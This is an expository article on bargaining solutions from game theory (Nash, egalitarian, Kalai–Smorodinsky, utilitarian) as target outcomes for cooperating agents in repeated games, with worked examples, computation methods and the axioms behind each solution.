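# Bargaining solutions as cooperative targets for agents in repeated games

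## Why does a cooperative agent need a rule for choosing an outcome?

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when two parties can both gain from cooperating but prefer different ways of doing it. The mathematician John Nash began the formal study of such rules in 1950, and four of them recur in the literature. The egalitarian solution maximizes the smaller of the two parties' gains, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gains, and the utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the payoffs. Nash had in mind trade between nations and talks between an employer and a union, but computer scientists have since applied the rules to artificial agents. An agent that wants to cooperate with a partner over many encounters needs a target outcome to propose and then try to sustain.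 This target consists of a pair of average payoffs and the joint play that produces it.

### From a payoff table to a feasible set

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds, and each cares about its average payoff. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 prefers Bach, player 2 prefers Stravinsky, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

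| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the players always meet at Bach, they average 4 and 1, and if they always meet at Stravinsky, they average 2 each. Strict alternation gives 3 and 1.5, and two evenings of Bach for each one of Stravinsky gives about 3.33 and 1.33. *Proof of the Folk Theorem* describes how to achieve any mixture whose proportions are fractions. The fractions are written with a common denominator, and the players repeat a cycle of that length in which each joint action appears as many times as its numerator. Longer cycles approximate any mixture that fractions cannot express.

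The feasible set contains every pair of average payoffs that the two players can reach through joint play. Because they can alternate between any two plans, the set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For the concert game it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2). If each player tossed a private coin every evening, they would miss each other half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75, which is worse for both than going to either concert together every night. A coin that both can see would let them coordinate as well as alternation does.

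*On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) shows that a fixed sequence of joint actions can reproduce any feasible pair of payoffs exactly, even when players discount the future. The discount factor (the weight on the next round relative to the present one) only has to exceed 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of cells in the payoff table. With four cells, the threshold is 0.75.

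At most points in the triangle, both players could do better. The exceptions form the Pareto frontier, the feasible payoff pairs at which neither player can gain without the other losing. In the concert game, the frontier is the edge from (2, 2) to (4, 1), along which player 2 loses half a point for every point player 1 gains.

### What equilibrium leaves open

A target outcome is of little use if one player would do better by abandoning it. A partner's ability to deter this depends on that player's maximin value, the highest average payoff the player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Player 1 can guarantee 4/3 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, which yields an expected 4 × 1/3 if player 2 goes to Bach and 2 × 2/3 if player 2 goes to Stravinsky. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing Bach with probability 2/3. Munoz de Cote and Littman point out in *A Polynomial-time Nash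 Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* that in a two-player game the maximin value is also the lowest payoff a hostile opponent can force on the player, so it measures the harshest punishment available.

Under the folk theorem for average payoffs, players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both of them more than their maximin values as a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one deviates, the other holds the deviator to its maximin value from then on. A gain from a single round doesn't affect the deviator's long-run average. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in two-player games the result also holds for players who discount future payoffs, if they are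 patient enough, even when the punisher must have reason to carry out the threat.

Both ends of the concert game's frontier lie above (4/3, 2/3), so every point between them passes the test. So do many of the inefficient points inside the triangle. Requiring efficiency removes those points but still leaves a continuum of candidates, each stable once both players expect it. Munoz de Cote and Littman call the choice among them "daunting".

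Agents that can compute or learn an equilibrium may still need a way to choose among several. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium of an average-payoff game. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that update their beliefs from past play and sample from those beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This guarantees stability, but when the equilibria form a continuum, it does not determine which one the agents reach.

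Leaving selection to the learning process can also go badly. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that noisy independent learners tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer choice for a player unsure of what its partner will do, even when another equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. If a designer specifies no rule, an outcome will still be selected, but by a process the designer has not examined.

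The difficulty also arises without infinite repetition. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two travellers who choose complete routes in advance and can shorten their delays by meeting at certain points. They prove that an equilibrium in fixed routes always exists and give an algorithm that lists the relevant equilibria. The list is finite but often contains several equilibria that divide the saved time differently, so they use bargaining solutions to choose among them.

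### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced situations of this kind to two ingredients. One is a feasible set of payoff pairs, which Nash took to be convex, bounded and closed. The other is a disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the players are assumed to get if they do not cooperate. A bargaining solution takes these two ingredients and returns a single point of the set. The translation to repeated games is mostly direct:

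| Bargaining problem | Repeated game | Concert game |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Joint plan for all rounds | "Alternate evenings" |
| Feasible set | Reachable pairs of average payoffs | Triangle (0, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2) |
| Lottery over agreements | Alternation, or a shared coin | (3, 1.5) from equal turns |
| Disagreement point | Payoffs without cooperation | (4/3, 2/3), if one uses maximin values |
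| Solution | Target outcome | One point on the frontier |

Nash justified the assumption that the set of feasible payoffs is convex by allowing players to agree on lotteries over outcomes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the movies and could toss a coin. In a repeated game, players can take turns instead.

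The disagreement point carries over less well to repeated games. In the case Nash analysed, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so what each gets without a deal is fixed. Players in a repeated game can hurt each other without consent, so what they get after failing to agree depends on what they then choose to do. The lecture notes *Bargaining* use the maximin values as the disagreement point, as Munoz de Cote and Littman do, whereas Stastny and colleagues use (0, 0), the payoffs when the players spend the evening apart. The choice matters because most of the rules use each player's advantage, which is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff. At (4, 1), the advantages are 8/3 and 1/3 with the maximin values, and 4 and 1 with (0, 0).

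Kıbrıs observes that the model also gives two negotiations the same solution if they have the same feasible set and disagreement point, however different they are in substance. What the parties need, deserve or have promised can affect the solution only through the payoffs.

Those payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences among gambles. To construct player 1's scale, we assign 0 to an evening apart and 1 to Bach together, then look for the gamble between these two that player 1 considers exactly as good as Stravinsky together. With the payoffs in the table, this is an even gamble, because 2 is halfway between 0 and 4, so Stravinsky gets 0.5. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Nash fixed *b* by setting the no-cooperation payoff to zero, but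 left *a* open.

The freedom to rescale has not mattered so far, because doubling all of player 2's numbers does not change which plans are efficient or which ones the players can sustain. But it does matter for a claim such as "player 1 gains more from Bach than player 2 loses". This claim requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and preferences among gambles do not supply one.

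### Symmetric and asymmetric games

The selection problem is easy to miss because many of the standard examples are symmetric. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, whenever the players can attain the payoffs (a, b), they can also attain (b, a). Their symmetric version of the concert game pays the players 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, and 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky. Almost anyone would suggest taking turns, which gives each player an average of 2.5.

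A short argument supports that intuition. Suppose a rule returns one efficient point and is impartial, meaning that it doesn't depend on which player is which, and suppose the disagreement payoffs are equal. Swapping the players' labels leaves a symmetric problem unchanged, so the rule must return the same point after the swap. That point must therefore give both players the same payoff, and efficiency requires the highest such payoff. The utilitarian solution is a partial exception because payoffs sum to 5 everywhere on this frontier, so turn-taking is one of its best outcomes but not the only one. The argument also assumes that the players can alternate or use a shared coin. If they randomize privately, they can get at most 1.25 each when their payoffs are equal.

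Agents do not always find even this easy solution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own preferred option in every round of such a game, whereas human players typically take turns. Prompting the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination.

In the asymmetric table, with (0, 0) as the fallback, different impartial rules select different outcomes. Bach every night gives the largest total, 5. Stravinsky every night gives the worse-off player the most, 2. Equal turns give the largest product of payoffs, 4.5. Impartiality can still rule out some equilibria. If the two concerts paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), Stastny and colleagues argue, no impartial standard would favour the latter, which has a lower total, more inequality and a worse minimum. But impartiality often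 leaves more than one defensible outcome, and partners who choose different ones can do very badly. If one player insists on Bach to maximise the total and the other insists on Stravinsky to help the worse-off player, both receive zero in every round, less than either could have guaranteed alone.

Stastny and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained agents separately and then paired them. The pairs typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game with one obvious way to cooperate. In two asymmetric games, results dropped slightly when both agents had the same standard for a good outcome and sharply when their standards differed.

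The asymmetry in the concert example depends on the choice of utility scales. If player 1's payoffs are halved, the payoffs from the two concerts become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the game is symmetric. Nash's definition counts a problem as symmetric if some choice of utility scales makes it so, which means the original table is symmetric too. The disagreement over the table is then about whether player 1's four points are really worth more than player 2's two.

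Other games stay asymmetric whatever the units. In a grid game that Munoz de Cote and Littman designed to be asymmetric, players A and B move at the same time. Reaching a goal adds 100 to a player's payoff, each move subtracts 10, and standing still subtracts nothing. The round ends when either player reaches a goal; otherwise, it continues after each step with probability 0.95. Player A has a near goal on the right, which it can reach only if B moves out of the way, and a far goal on the left, but B can finish before A gets there. Each player's maximin value is 0.

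The two joint plans that matter differ in whether B scores. In the first, B hangs back one square, then both walk left and score together, for average payoffs of 32.13 to A and 42.13 to B. In the second, B steps aside to the right and lets A score alone, for 85 to A and −10 to B. Mixing the plans lets the players trade payoffs at nearly one point for one point. They can sustain any mixture that leaves B above zero, so A's average can rise to almost 74.9. No rescaling of the payoffs makes this range of outcomes symmetric. Walking left delays B by only one move and still gives A 32, whereas A's largest sustainable payoff leaves B with almost nothing.

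Munoz de Cote and Littman ran several algorithms on the game. One computes a correlated equilibrium at each position, which is a coordinated plan that no player wants to depart from. It settled on the walk to the left every round. Their own algorithm, which aims at the egalitarian solution, had B step aside in roughly one round in ten, giving each player 37.2. Both results are Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Player A gets about 5 points more under the second, and player B gets about 5 points more under the first.

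## Which outcome does each of the four solutions pick?

The table below gives a formula for each solution. In it, (x₁, x₂) is a pair of average payoffs and (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point, so the players' advantages are x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂. Each player's ideal payoff, I₁ or I₂, is the most it could get while the other player still gets at least its disagreement payoff.

| Solution | Formula | Where to look on a graph |
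|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximize x₁ + x₂ | The corner that a line of slope −1 touches last as it moves outwards |
| Egalitarian | Maximize the smaller of x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂ | The 45-degree line that rises from the disagreement point |
| Nash | Maximize (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), with neither advantage negative | The point where the highest hyperbola touches the frontier |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Frontier point with (x₁ − d₁)/(I₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(I₂ − d₂) | The line from the disagreement point to the ideal point (I₁, I₂) |

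The product formula comes from Nash's 1950 paper. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's axioms with a different set of four and showed that these also lead to a single solution. Kalai (1977) introduced the egalitarian solution to the bargaining literature in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*.

Contour lines make the differences easier to see. Points with the same total payoff lie on a straight line of slope −1. Points with the same smaller advantage lie on an L-shaped line whose corner sits on the 45-degree line, because extra payoff for the player who is already ahead does not raise the smaller advantage. Points with the same product of advantages lie on a hyperbola, which bends more than the straight line but less sharply than the L. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead uses the ideal point, which gives both players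 their best case at once and is usually impossible to reach. The solution is where the line towards that point crosses the frontier.

The Nash formula needs its restriction because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The utilitarian formula omits the disagreement point because subtracting d₁ and d₂ would lower every total by the same amount. It can therefore select an outcome that leaves one player worse off than no cooperation. The lecture notes *Barganing solutions* (2026) prevent this by deleting every point that gives either player less than its disagreement payoff, on the assumption that the player would reject it. Deleting these points never changes the egalitarian or Nash solution, but it can change the utilitarian one.

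### Finding the point on a frontier with straight edges

If the players have finitely many joint plans in each round, the feasible set is a polygon and its Pareto frontier is a chain of straight edges. Each corner is a single plan, and each point along an edge is a mixture of the plans at its two ends. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, prove that the egalitarian solution can always be reached with at most two joint actions, and Shedlezki and Agmon observe the same of all four solutions. An agent can therefore find its target by checking the corners and edges.

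As an illustration, suppose the frontier has corners at (0, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 0), and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

The utilitarian solution, the easiest of the four to compute, is (4, 5), where the payoffs total 9, compared with 6 and 7 at the other corners. Checking the corners is enough because the total changes at a constant rate along each straight edge, so it cannot peak between them.

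To find the egalitarian solution, we compare the two players' advantages at each corner and look for the edge with a different player ahead at each end. Player 2 is ahead by 1 at (4, 5), and player 1 is ahead by 7 at (7, 0). The 45-degree line crosses this edge one eighth of the way along, at (4.375, 4.375). In general, the second plan's share of rounds is the lead at the first corner divided by the sum of the two leads, which is equivalent to Tossou and colleagues' formula. If the same player is behind at both ends of an edge, no mixture equalizes the advantages, and the best point on the edge is the end that gives this player more.

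The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the players' ideal payoffs, which are at the two ends of the frontier after we cut off any part that leaves a player below its disagreement payoff. Here they are 7 for player 1 and 6 for player 2. We then repeat the egalitarian calculation with fractions of the ideal advantage instead of points. At (4, 5) the fractions are 4/7 and 5/6, and at (7, 0) they are 1 and 0, so they become equal on the same edge as before. The solution is about (4.62, 3.96), where each player gets 66% of its ideal advantage. Unlike the 45-degree line, which can miss the frontier, the line to the ideal point always meets it, because player 2 gets its full ideal advantage at one end and player 1 gets its own at the other.

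The Nash solution maximizes the product of advantages. To find the best point on an edge, we extend the edge in both directions until it meets the horizontal and vertical lines through the disagreement point. The midpoint of this extended line has the largest product. If the midpoint lies on the edge, it is the Nash solution. If it lies beyond one end, that end is the best point on the edge, and we check the neighbouring edge. In the example, the midpoint for the upper edge is (12, 3), far beyond its right-hand end, and the midpoint for the lower edge is (3.5, 5.83), beyond its left-hand end. The best point on both edges is therefore their shared corner (4, 5), which is the Nash solution.

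The Nash solution can be understood as comparing percentage gains and losses. A small move along the frontier raises the product if it raises one player's advantage by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Neither direction from (4, 5) does this. Moving right raises player 1's advantage by 25% and lowers player 2's by about 33% for each point player 1 gains. Moving left lowers player 1's advantage by 25% and raises player 2's by only 5% for each point player 1 loses.

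### Turning the point into a schedule

At a corner, the players repeat one plan, so they need no schedule. For a point between corners, they need to play two plans in the right proportions and in step with each other. Tossou and colleagues use a simple rule in which both agents choose each round's plan to keep the shares of past play as close as possible to the target shares. Both agents see the same history, so they make the same choice without a shared random signal, provided they have agreed in advance on how to break ties. Each plan's number of rounds stays within about one of its target, and the effect of this gap on the average payoffs shrinks as play continues.

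The target does not determine the order of play. In *Repeated games for MAS*, a survey of repeated games for multi-agent systems, Burkov and Chaib-draa describe each player's strategy as a machine whose cooperative states form a cycle. A deviation sends the machine through a limited run of punishment states before it returns to the start of the cycle. They point out that many sequences can produce the same average payoffs, which leaves an overwhelming number of possible machines. Two agents with the same target can therefore miscoordinate if one expects turns to alternate and the other expects them in blocks. When only average payoffs matter, neither player has reason to prefer one order to another, so any convention works.

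### The grid game

In the asymmetric grid game of Munoz de Cote and Littman, the frontier runs from (32.13, 42.13), where A and B walk left and score together, to (85, −10), where B steps aside and A scores alone. The disagreement point is (0, 0). If B steps aside in a fraction *t* of the rounds, A averages 32.13 + 52.87*t* and B averages 42.13 − 52.13*t*. The paper reports only the egalitarian payoffs. The other figures in the table are calculated here from the same two endpoints.

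| Solution | Share of rounds in which B steps aside | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 9.5% | 37.2 | 37.2 | 74.3 |
| Nash | 10.0% | 37.4 | 36.9 | 74.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 29.4% | 47.7 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| Utilitarian, if neither player may fall below 0 | 80.8% | 74.9 | 0 | 74.9 |
| Utilitarian | 100% | 85 | −10 | 75 |

**Egalitarian.** B leads by 10 points at the first corner and A leads by 95 at the second, so B should step aside in 10/105 of the rounds, or two in every 21. The pair walk left in the other 19. Each player collects 780.47 points over the 21 rounds, an average of 37.2 per round.

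The **Nash** solution is (37.4, 36.9). The extended edge meets the axes at (74.9, 0) and (0, 73.8), and the midpoint between them is the solution because it lies on the edge itself. If B steps aside once every ten rounds, the payoffs match these to one decimal place.

**Kalai–Smorodinsky.** A's ideal payoff is 74.9 and B's is 42.13. This solution picks (47.7, 26.8), where the line from (0, 0) to (74.9, 42.13) crosses the frontier and each player gets about 64% of its ideal advantage. Stepping aside in five of every 17 rounds comes very close to this outcome.

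The **utilitarian** solution is the far corner, where B steps aside every round, because each time B does so, A gains 52.87 points and B loses 52.13, raising the total by 0.74. The total there is only 1% higher than when the two always walk left together, but A's payoff is more than two and a half times as high and B's falls below 0. If neither player may fall below its disagreement payoff, the solution is (74.9, 0) instead. A schedule that the players can sustain must leave B slightly more than 0, and B averages 0.025 if it steps aside in 21 rounds out of 26.

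The Kalai–Smorodinsky figure is based on the assumption that the edge between the two published corners is the whole frontier. This is slightly inaccurate, because B waits for one step at the start of the walk to the left. Without the wait, B would do slightly better, getting about 44.4 given the game's step costs and 0.95 chance of continuing. Even if B's ideal payoff were that high, the solution would move by less than one point for each player.

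#### Why two of the solutions almost coincide

The egalitarian and Nash solutions differ by less than half a point for each player because the edge has a slope of about −0.986. When the Nash solution lies partway along an edge, the ratio of player B's advantage to player A's equals the steepness of that edge. Here, player B's advantage is 36.9 and player A's is 37.4, a ratio of about 0.986. If the slope were exactly −1, the advantages would be equal and the two solutions would be identical. How close the solutions are depends on the units used to measure each player's payoffs, as a later section explains.

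The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on where the frontier ends. A's ideal advantage is about 1.8 times B's, and the solution keeps this ratio, so A gets 47.7 and B gets 26.8. If the edge continued up to (0, 73.8), the feasible points above the disagreement payoffs would form a triangle whose corners are the disagreement point and each player's best point. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* treats such triangles as the simplest bargaining problems, and on them both solutions give each player half of its ideal advantage. The Nash solution would be the same in this larger set, so the whole distance between the two solutions in the grid game arises because outcomes that give B more than 42.13 are not feasible.

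A's ideal payoff also depends on the requirement that B get at least 0. If we used A's unrestricted maximum of 85, the line would cross the frontier at about (49.8, 24.7), and A would gain two points because of an outcome that B would never accept. The same paper uses the name "independence of non-individually-rational alternatives" for the requirement that such outcomes have no influence.

Which solutions agree depends on the game. In the concert game, with an evening apart as the fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both pick equal turns, while the egalitarian solution picks a different outcome. The agreement between the Nash and egalitarian solutions in the grid game therefore doesn't mean that an agent designer can use them interchangeably.

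The choice of solution may matter less in some settings. Shedlezki and Agmon applied all four solutions to their two travellers on random graphs and grid maps, measuring utility as time saved. Among the cases with more than one equilibrium, each traveller's average travel time was nearly the same under all four. The utilitarian solution did best on total travel time and the egalitarian solution worst. Because these are averages over many cases, large differences in single cases could have cancelled out if neither traveller was regularly in the stronger position.

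### Ties and the leximin refinement

The utilitarian solution does not select a single target when the best edge has a slope of exactly −1, because every outcome on that edge has the same total. This happens in another grid game by Munoz de Cote and Littman, modelled on the game of chicken, where both players prefer the central path. One plan gives the first player 83.14 and the second 84.05, and another plan reverses these payoffs. The total is 167.19 under either plan and under every mixture of the two, so they are all tied. The other three solutions pick the midpoint, which the players reach by alternating between the two plans.

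Outcomes can tie under the egalitarian solution when one player's payoff can rise without lowering the other's. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the available plans pay (1, 6), (3, 4) and (3, 3). Player 1 can get at most 3, so the smaller advantage cannot exceed 3. The plans paying (3, 4) and (3, 3) both reach this maximum, as does any mixture of them. The plan paying (3, 3) gives equal payoffs, but player 2 could get one more point under (3, 4) without lowering player 1's payoff.

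The usual remedy is the leximin rule, short for "lexicographic maximin", which Tossou and colleagues build into their definition of the egalitarian solution. It first maximizes the smaller advantage, then, among the outcomes that tie, maximizes the better-off player's advantage. In the example, it selects (3, 4). The refined solution always exists, has unique payoffs, and is on the Pareto frontier.

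This also settles a discrepancy between two common definitions of the egalitarian solution. The economist Rachmilevitch defines it as the point where the 45-degree line meets the Pareto frontier. The example has no such point, because player 2 is ahead everywhere on the frontier, which runs from (1, 6) to (3, 4). The other definition, which maximizes the smaller advantage, still gives an answer, but the two players' advantages are unequal. Tossou and colleagues prove that this can happen only if a single joint action achieves the solution and gives the player with the lower ideal advantage that full ideal advantage. Here that is player 1, who gets its maximum of 3. In the grid game, the 45-degree line crosses an edge on which A gains whenever B loses, so the definitions agree and leximin changes nothing.

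Near a tie, a tiny change in payoffs can move the solution a long way. In a game that Tossou and colleagues construct, one joint action pays 0.5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and every other joint action pays both players 0.5. Player 1 gets 0.5 whatever happens, so leximin gives player 2 the full 1. If one of the other joint actions instead pays both players 0.51, the smaller advantage can rise by 0.01, so the solution moves to 0.51 each and player 2 loses 0.49. An agent estimating payoffs from noisy results would need many rounds to tell the two games apart, and until then it could not know which outcome to aim for.

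## What principles does each solution satisfy, and what does it give up?

The formulas alone give a designer no reason to prefer one solution to another. Economists usually look for reasons with the axiomatic method, listing the properties a good rule should have and working out which rules have them. Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read such a list. Nash meant his to describe how rational people bargain, so a property belongs on it if real negotiations have that property. An arbitrator would read the same list as requirements for a fair recommendation. The designer of a cooperative agent is closer to the arbitrator, but the partner also has to follow the recommendation in every round.

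### Six axioms

In the table, F(S, d) is the payoff pair (F₁, F₂) that a rule picks for feasible set S and disagreement point d. T is another feasible set with the same disagreement point.

| Axiom | In symbols | In repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No x in S has x₁ ≥ F₁ and x₂ ≥ F₂ with at least one of them strict | No other schedule would help one player at no cost to the other |
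| Symmetry | If d₁ = d₂, and (b, a) is in S whenever (a, b) is, then F₁ = F₂ | If the game looks the same from both seats, both players average the same |
| Scale invariance | If every payoff xᵢ becomes aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0, then Fᵢ becomes aᵢFᵢ + bᵢ | Multiplying one player's rewards by ten does not change the schedule |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If T lies inside S and F(S, d) is in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d) | Losing outcomes that the players were not aiming at does not change the target |
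| Individual monotonicity | If S lies inside T and player j's ideal payoff is the same in both, then the other player's payoff is at least as high in T | New plans that leave the partner's best case alone never hurt a player |
| Strong monotonicity | If S lies inside T, both players' payoffs are at least as high in T | New plans never hurt anyone |

Stastny and colleagues call Pareto optimality uncontroversial, along with impartiality, which is closely related to symmetry. Nash defended Pareto optimality by arguing that each player wants as much as possible from the bargain, and he took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. His efficiency condition is weaker than the one in the table because it excludes an outcome only if both players could do strictly better. This condition, called weak Pareto optimality, matters later for the egalitarian solution.

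Scale invariance follows from the utility theory. Two tables that differ only in the unit or zero of a player's utility scale describe the same situation, so they should get the same answer. Nash built this property into his definition of utility rather than listing it among his conditions on the solution. All four solutions satisfy a weaker property, translation invariance, which covers only shifts in the zero.

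Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the contested axiom. Nash argued for it by imagining two people who would agree on a certain outcome if everything in a large set were available. They should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the other outcomes, since they would not choose those anyway. The promise leaves them with a smaller set, and their choice should be the same. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence", because the usual name assumes that the lost alternatives were irrelevant. He reports that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected to it in 1957. A contraction can remove the outcomes that favour one player and leave those that favour the other, which might seem to call for some adjustment to the choice.

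The axiom applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed, and in a repeated game a new action can move that point. Suppose player 2 in the concert game gets a third option, staying at home, which pays both players 0. No cooperative schedule would use it, and the feasible set does not change. But player 2 can now hold player 1's payoff down to 0, when previously the lowest possible was 4/3. If the agents use maximin values as the disagreement point, the Nash solution moves from (3, 1.5) to about (2.33, 1.83). An action that nobody intends to play can therefore change the proposal, even under a rule that satisfies the axiom, if the action works as a threat.

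### Nash's theorem

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that this rule maximizes the product of the advantages. On the frontier from the previous section, with corners at (0, 6), (4, 5) and (7, 0) and disagreement at (0, 0), the largest product is at (4, 5).

Because of scale invariance, we can first rescale the payoffs so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Dividing player 1's payoffs by 4 and player 2's by 5 does this, and moves the other corners to (0, 1.2) and (1.75, 0).

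In the new units, no feasible point has a total above 2. Suppose a feasible point (1 + a, 1 + b) did, so that a + b is positive. The feasible set is convex, so it also contains the points (1 + ta, 1 + tb) for every t between 0 and 1. Their product is 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab, which is above 1 when t is small. But the largest product in the set is 1, so no such point exists. In the example, the totals at the three corners are 1.2, 2 and 1.75.

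The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Nash enclosed it in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the 45-degree line. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry would require equal payoffs and Pareto optimality would require the highest equal payoffs, so the rule would have to pick (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must pick (1, 1) there too. In the original units, this point is (4, 5).

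In the rescaled game, (1, 1) has the largest total and equal gains, so it is also the utilitarian and egalitarian solution. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, observed that people who compare utilities in a negotiation may want efficiency, meaning the largest total, or equity, meaning a fair share of the profit. Under some choice of units, the Nash solution achieves both. If the players can pay each other in money and value it linearly, no rescaling is needed. They maximize the total and split the profit equally, as Nash noted at the end of his paper.

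Dropping an axiom shows which solutions it rules out. Dropping symmetry admits a family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximize (x₁ − d₁)ᵖ(x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ. Kıbrıs interprets *p* as player 1's bargaining power; when the players divide one unit of payoff, player 1 gets *p*. Dropping Pareto optimality admits only one more rule, which always selects the disagreement point. Dropping scale invariance admits the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions.

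### When a new option makes a player worse off

The Nash solution held its central place for about 25 years. *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010) recounts that the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions seriously challenged it in the mid-1970s.

Kalai and Smorodinsky based their argument on an example. Suppose the joint plans give payoffs of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), with disagreement at (0, 0). The game is symmetric, and the Nash solution is to play the last plan every round. Then the players discover a new plan that gives (1, 0.7). The product of its payoffs is 0.7, compared with 0.5625 for the old plan, and no mixture has a higher product, so the Nash solution is now to play the new plan every round. This change raises player 1's payoff by 0.25 and lowers player 2's by 0.05.

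Player 2 has reason to complain, because its payoff falls even though its options have improved. For any payoff above 0 that player 1 might get, the most that player 2 can get has gone up, and at 0 it is unchanged. When player 1 gets 0.75, for example, player 2's maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both players gain. Each player's ideal payoff is 1 before and after the discovery, so the solution stays on the 45-degree line, and each player's payoff rises from 0.75 to 10/13, or about 0.77. They reach this by using the new plan in ten rounds out of 13 and the plan that pays (0, 1) in the other three.

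Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, kept Nash's other three axioms, and proved that only their solution satisfies all four. Their proof, as Kıbrıs presents it, uses a symmetric set inside the feasible set, rather than one that contains it as in Nash's proof.

In units where the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both ideal payoffs are 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is some point (x, x). If players can always throw payoff away, the smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1) is also feasible. This set is symmetric, so the rule must pick (x, x) there. Expanding it to the full feasible set leaves both ideal payoffs at 1, so by individual monotonicity neither player can lose. Because (x, x) is on the frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the rule must still pick (x, x). The argument only uses expansions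 that change neither player's ideal payoff, and Kıbrıs credits Roth with observing that a monotonicity axiom restricted to such cases is enough.

### When losing an unused option changes the target

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives in exchange. Suppose the plans pay (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the feasible set is the triangle under the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. All the impartial rules accept (0.5, 0.5), which the players can reach by using the last plan every round. Suppose the plan that pays (1, 0) then becomes unavailable, which caps player 1's payoff at 0.5. The players were not using that plan, and their old target is still feasible. The Nash and egalitarian solutions stay at (0.5, 0.5). But player 1's ideal payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.5, while player 2's is still 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives player 2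 twice as much as player 1. It moves to (1/3, 2/3), and the players have to use the plan that pays (0, 1) in every third round.

Someone who shares Luce and Raiffa's doubts may think this is correct, since player 1's prospects have shrunk. But it makes the solution harder for an agent to use in practice. To compute its target, the agent needs to know each player's best possible payoff, counting plans that neither will ever carry out, and it can end up arguing with its partner about whether such a plan was ever available.

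Both examples also give player 2 an incentive to manipulate which plans are available. Under the Nash solution, a player 2 that discovered the plan paying (1, 0.7) would do best to hide it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, player 2 would want to remove the plan paying (1, 0), even though the players weren't going to use it. Which incentive matters more depends on whether agents in the setting find it easier to hide options or to remove them.

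The same example in reverse shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not strongly monotonic. If the plan that pays (1, 0) becomes available again, player 2's payoff drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Individual monotonicity allows this because player 1's ideal payoff has changed.

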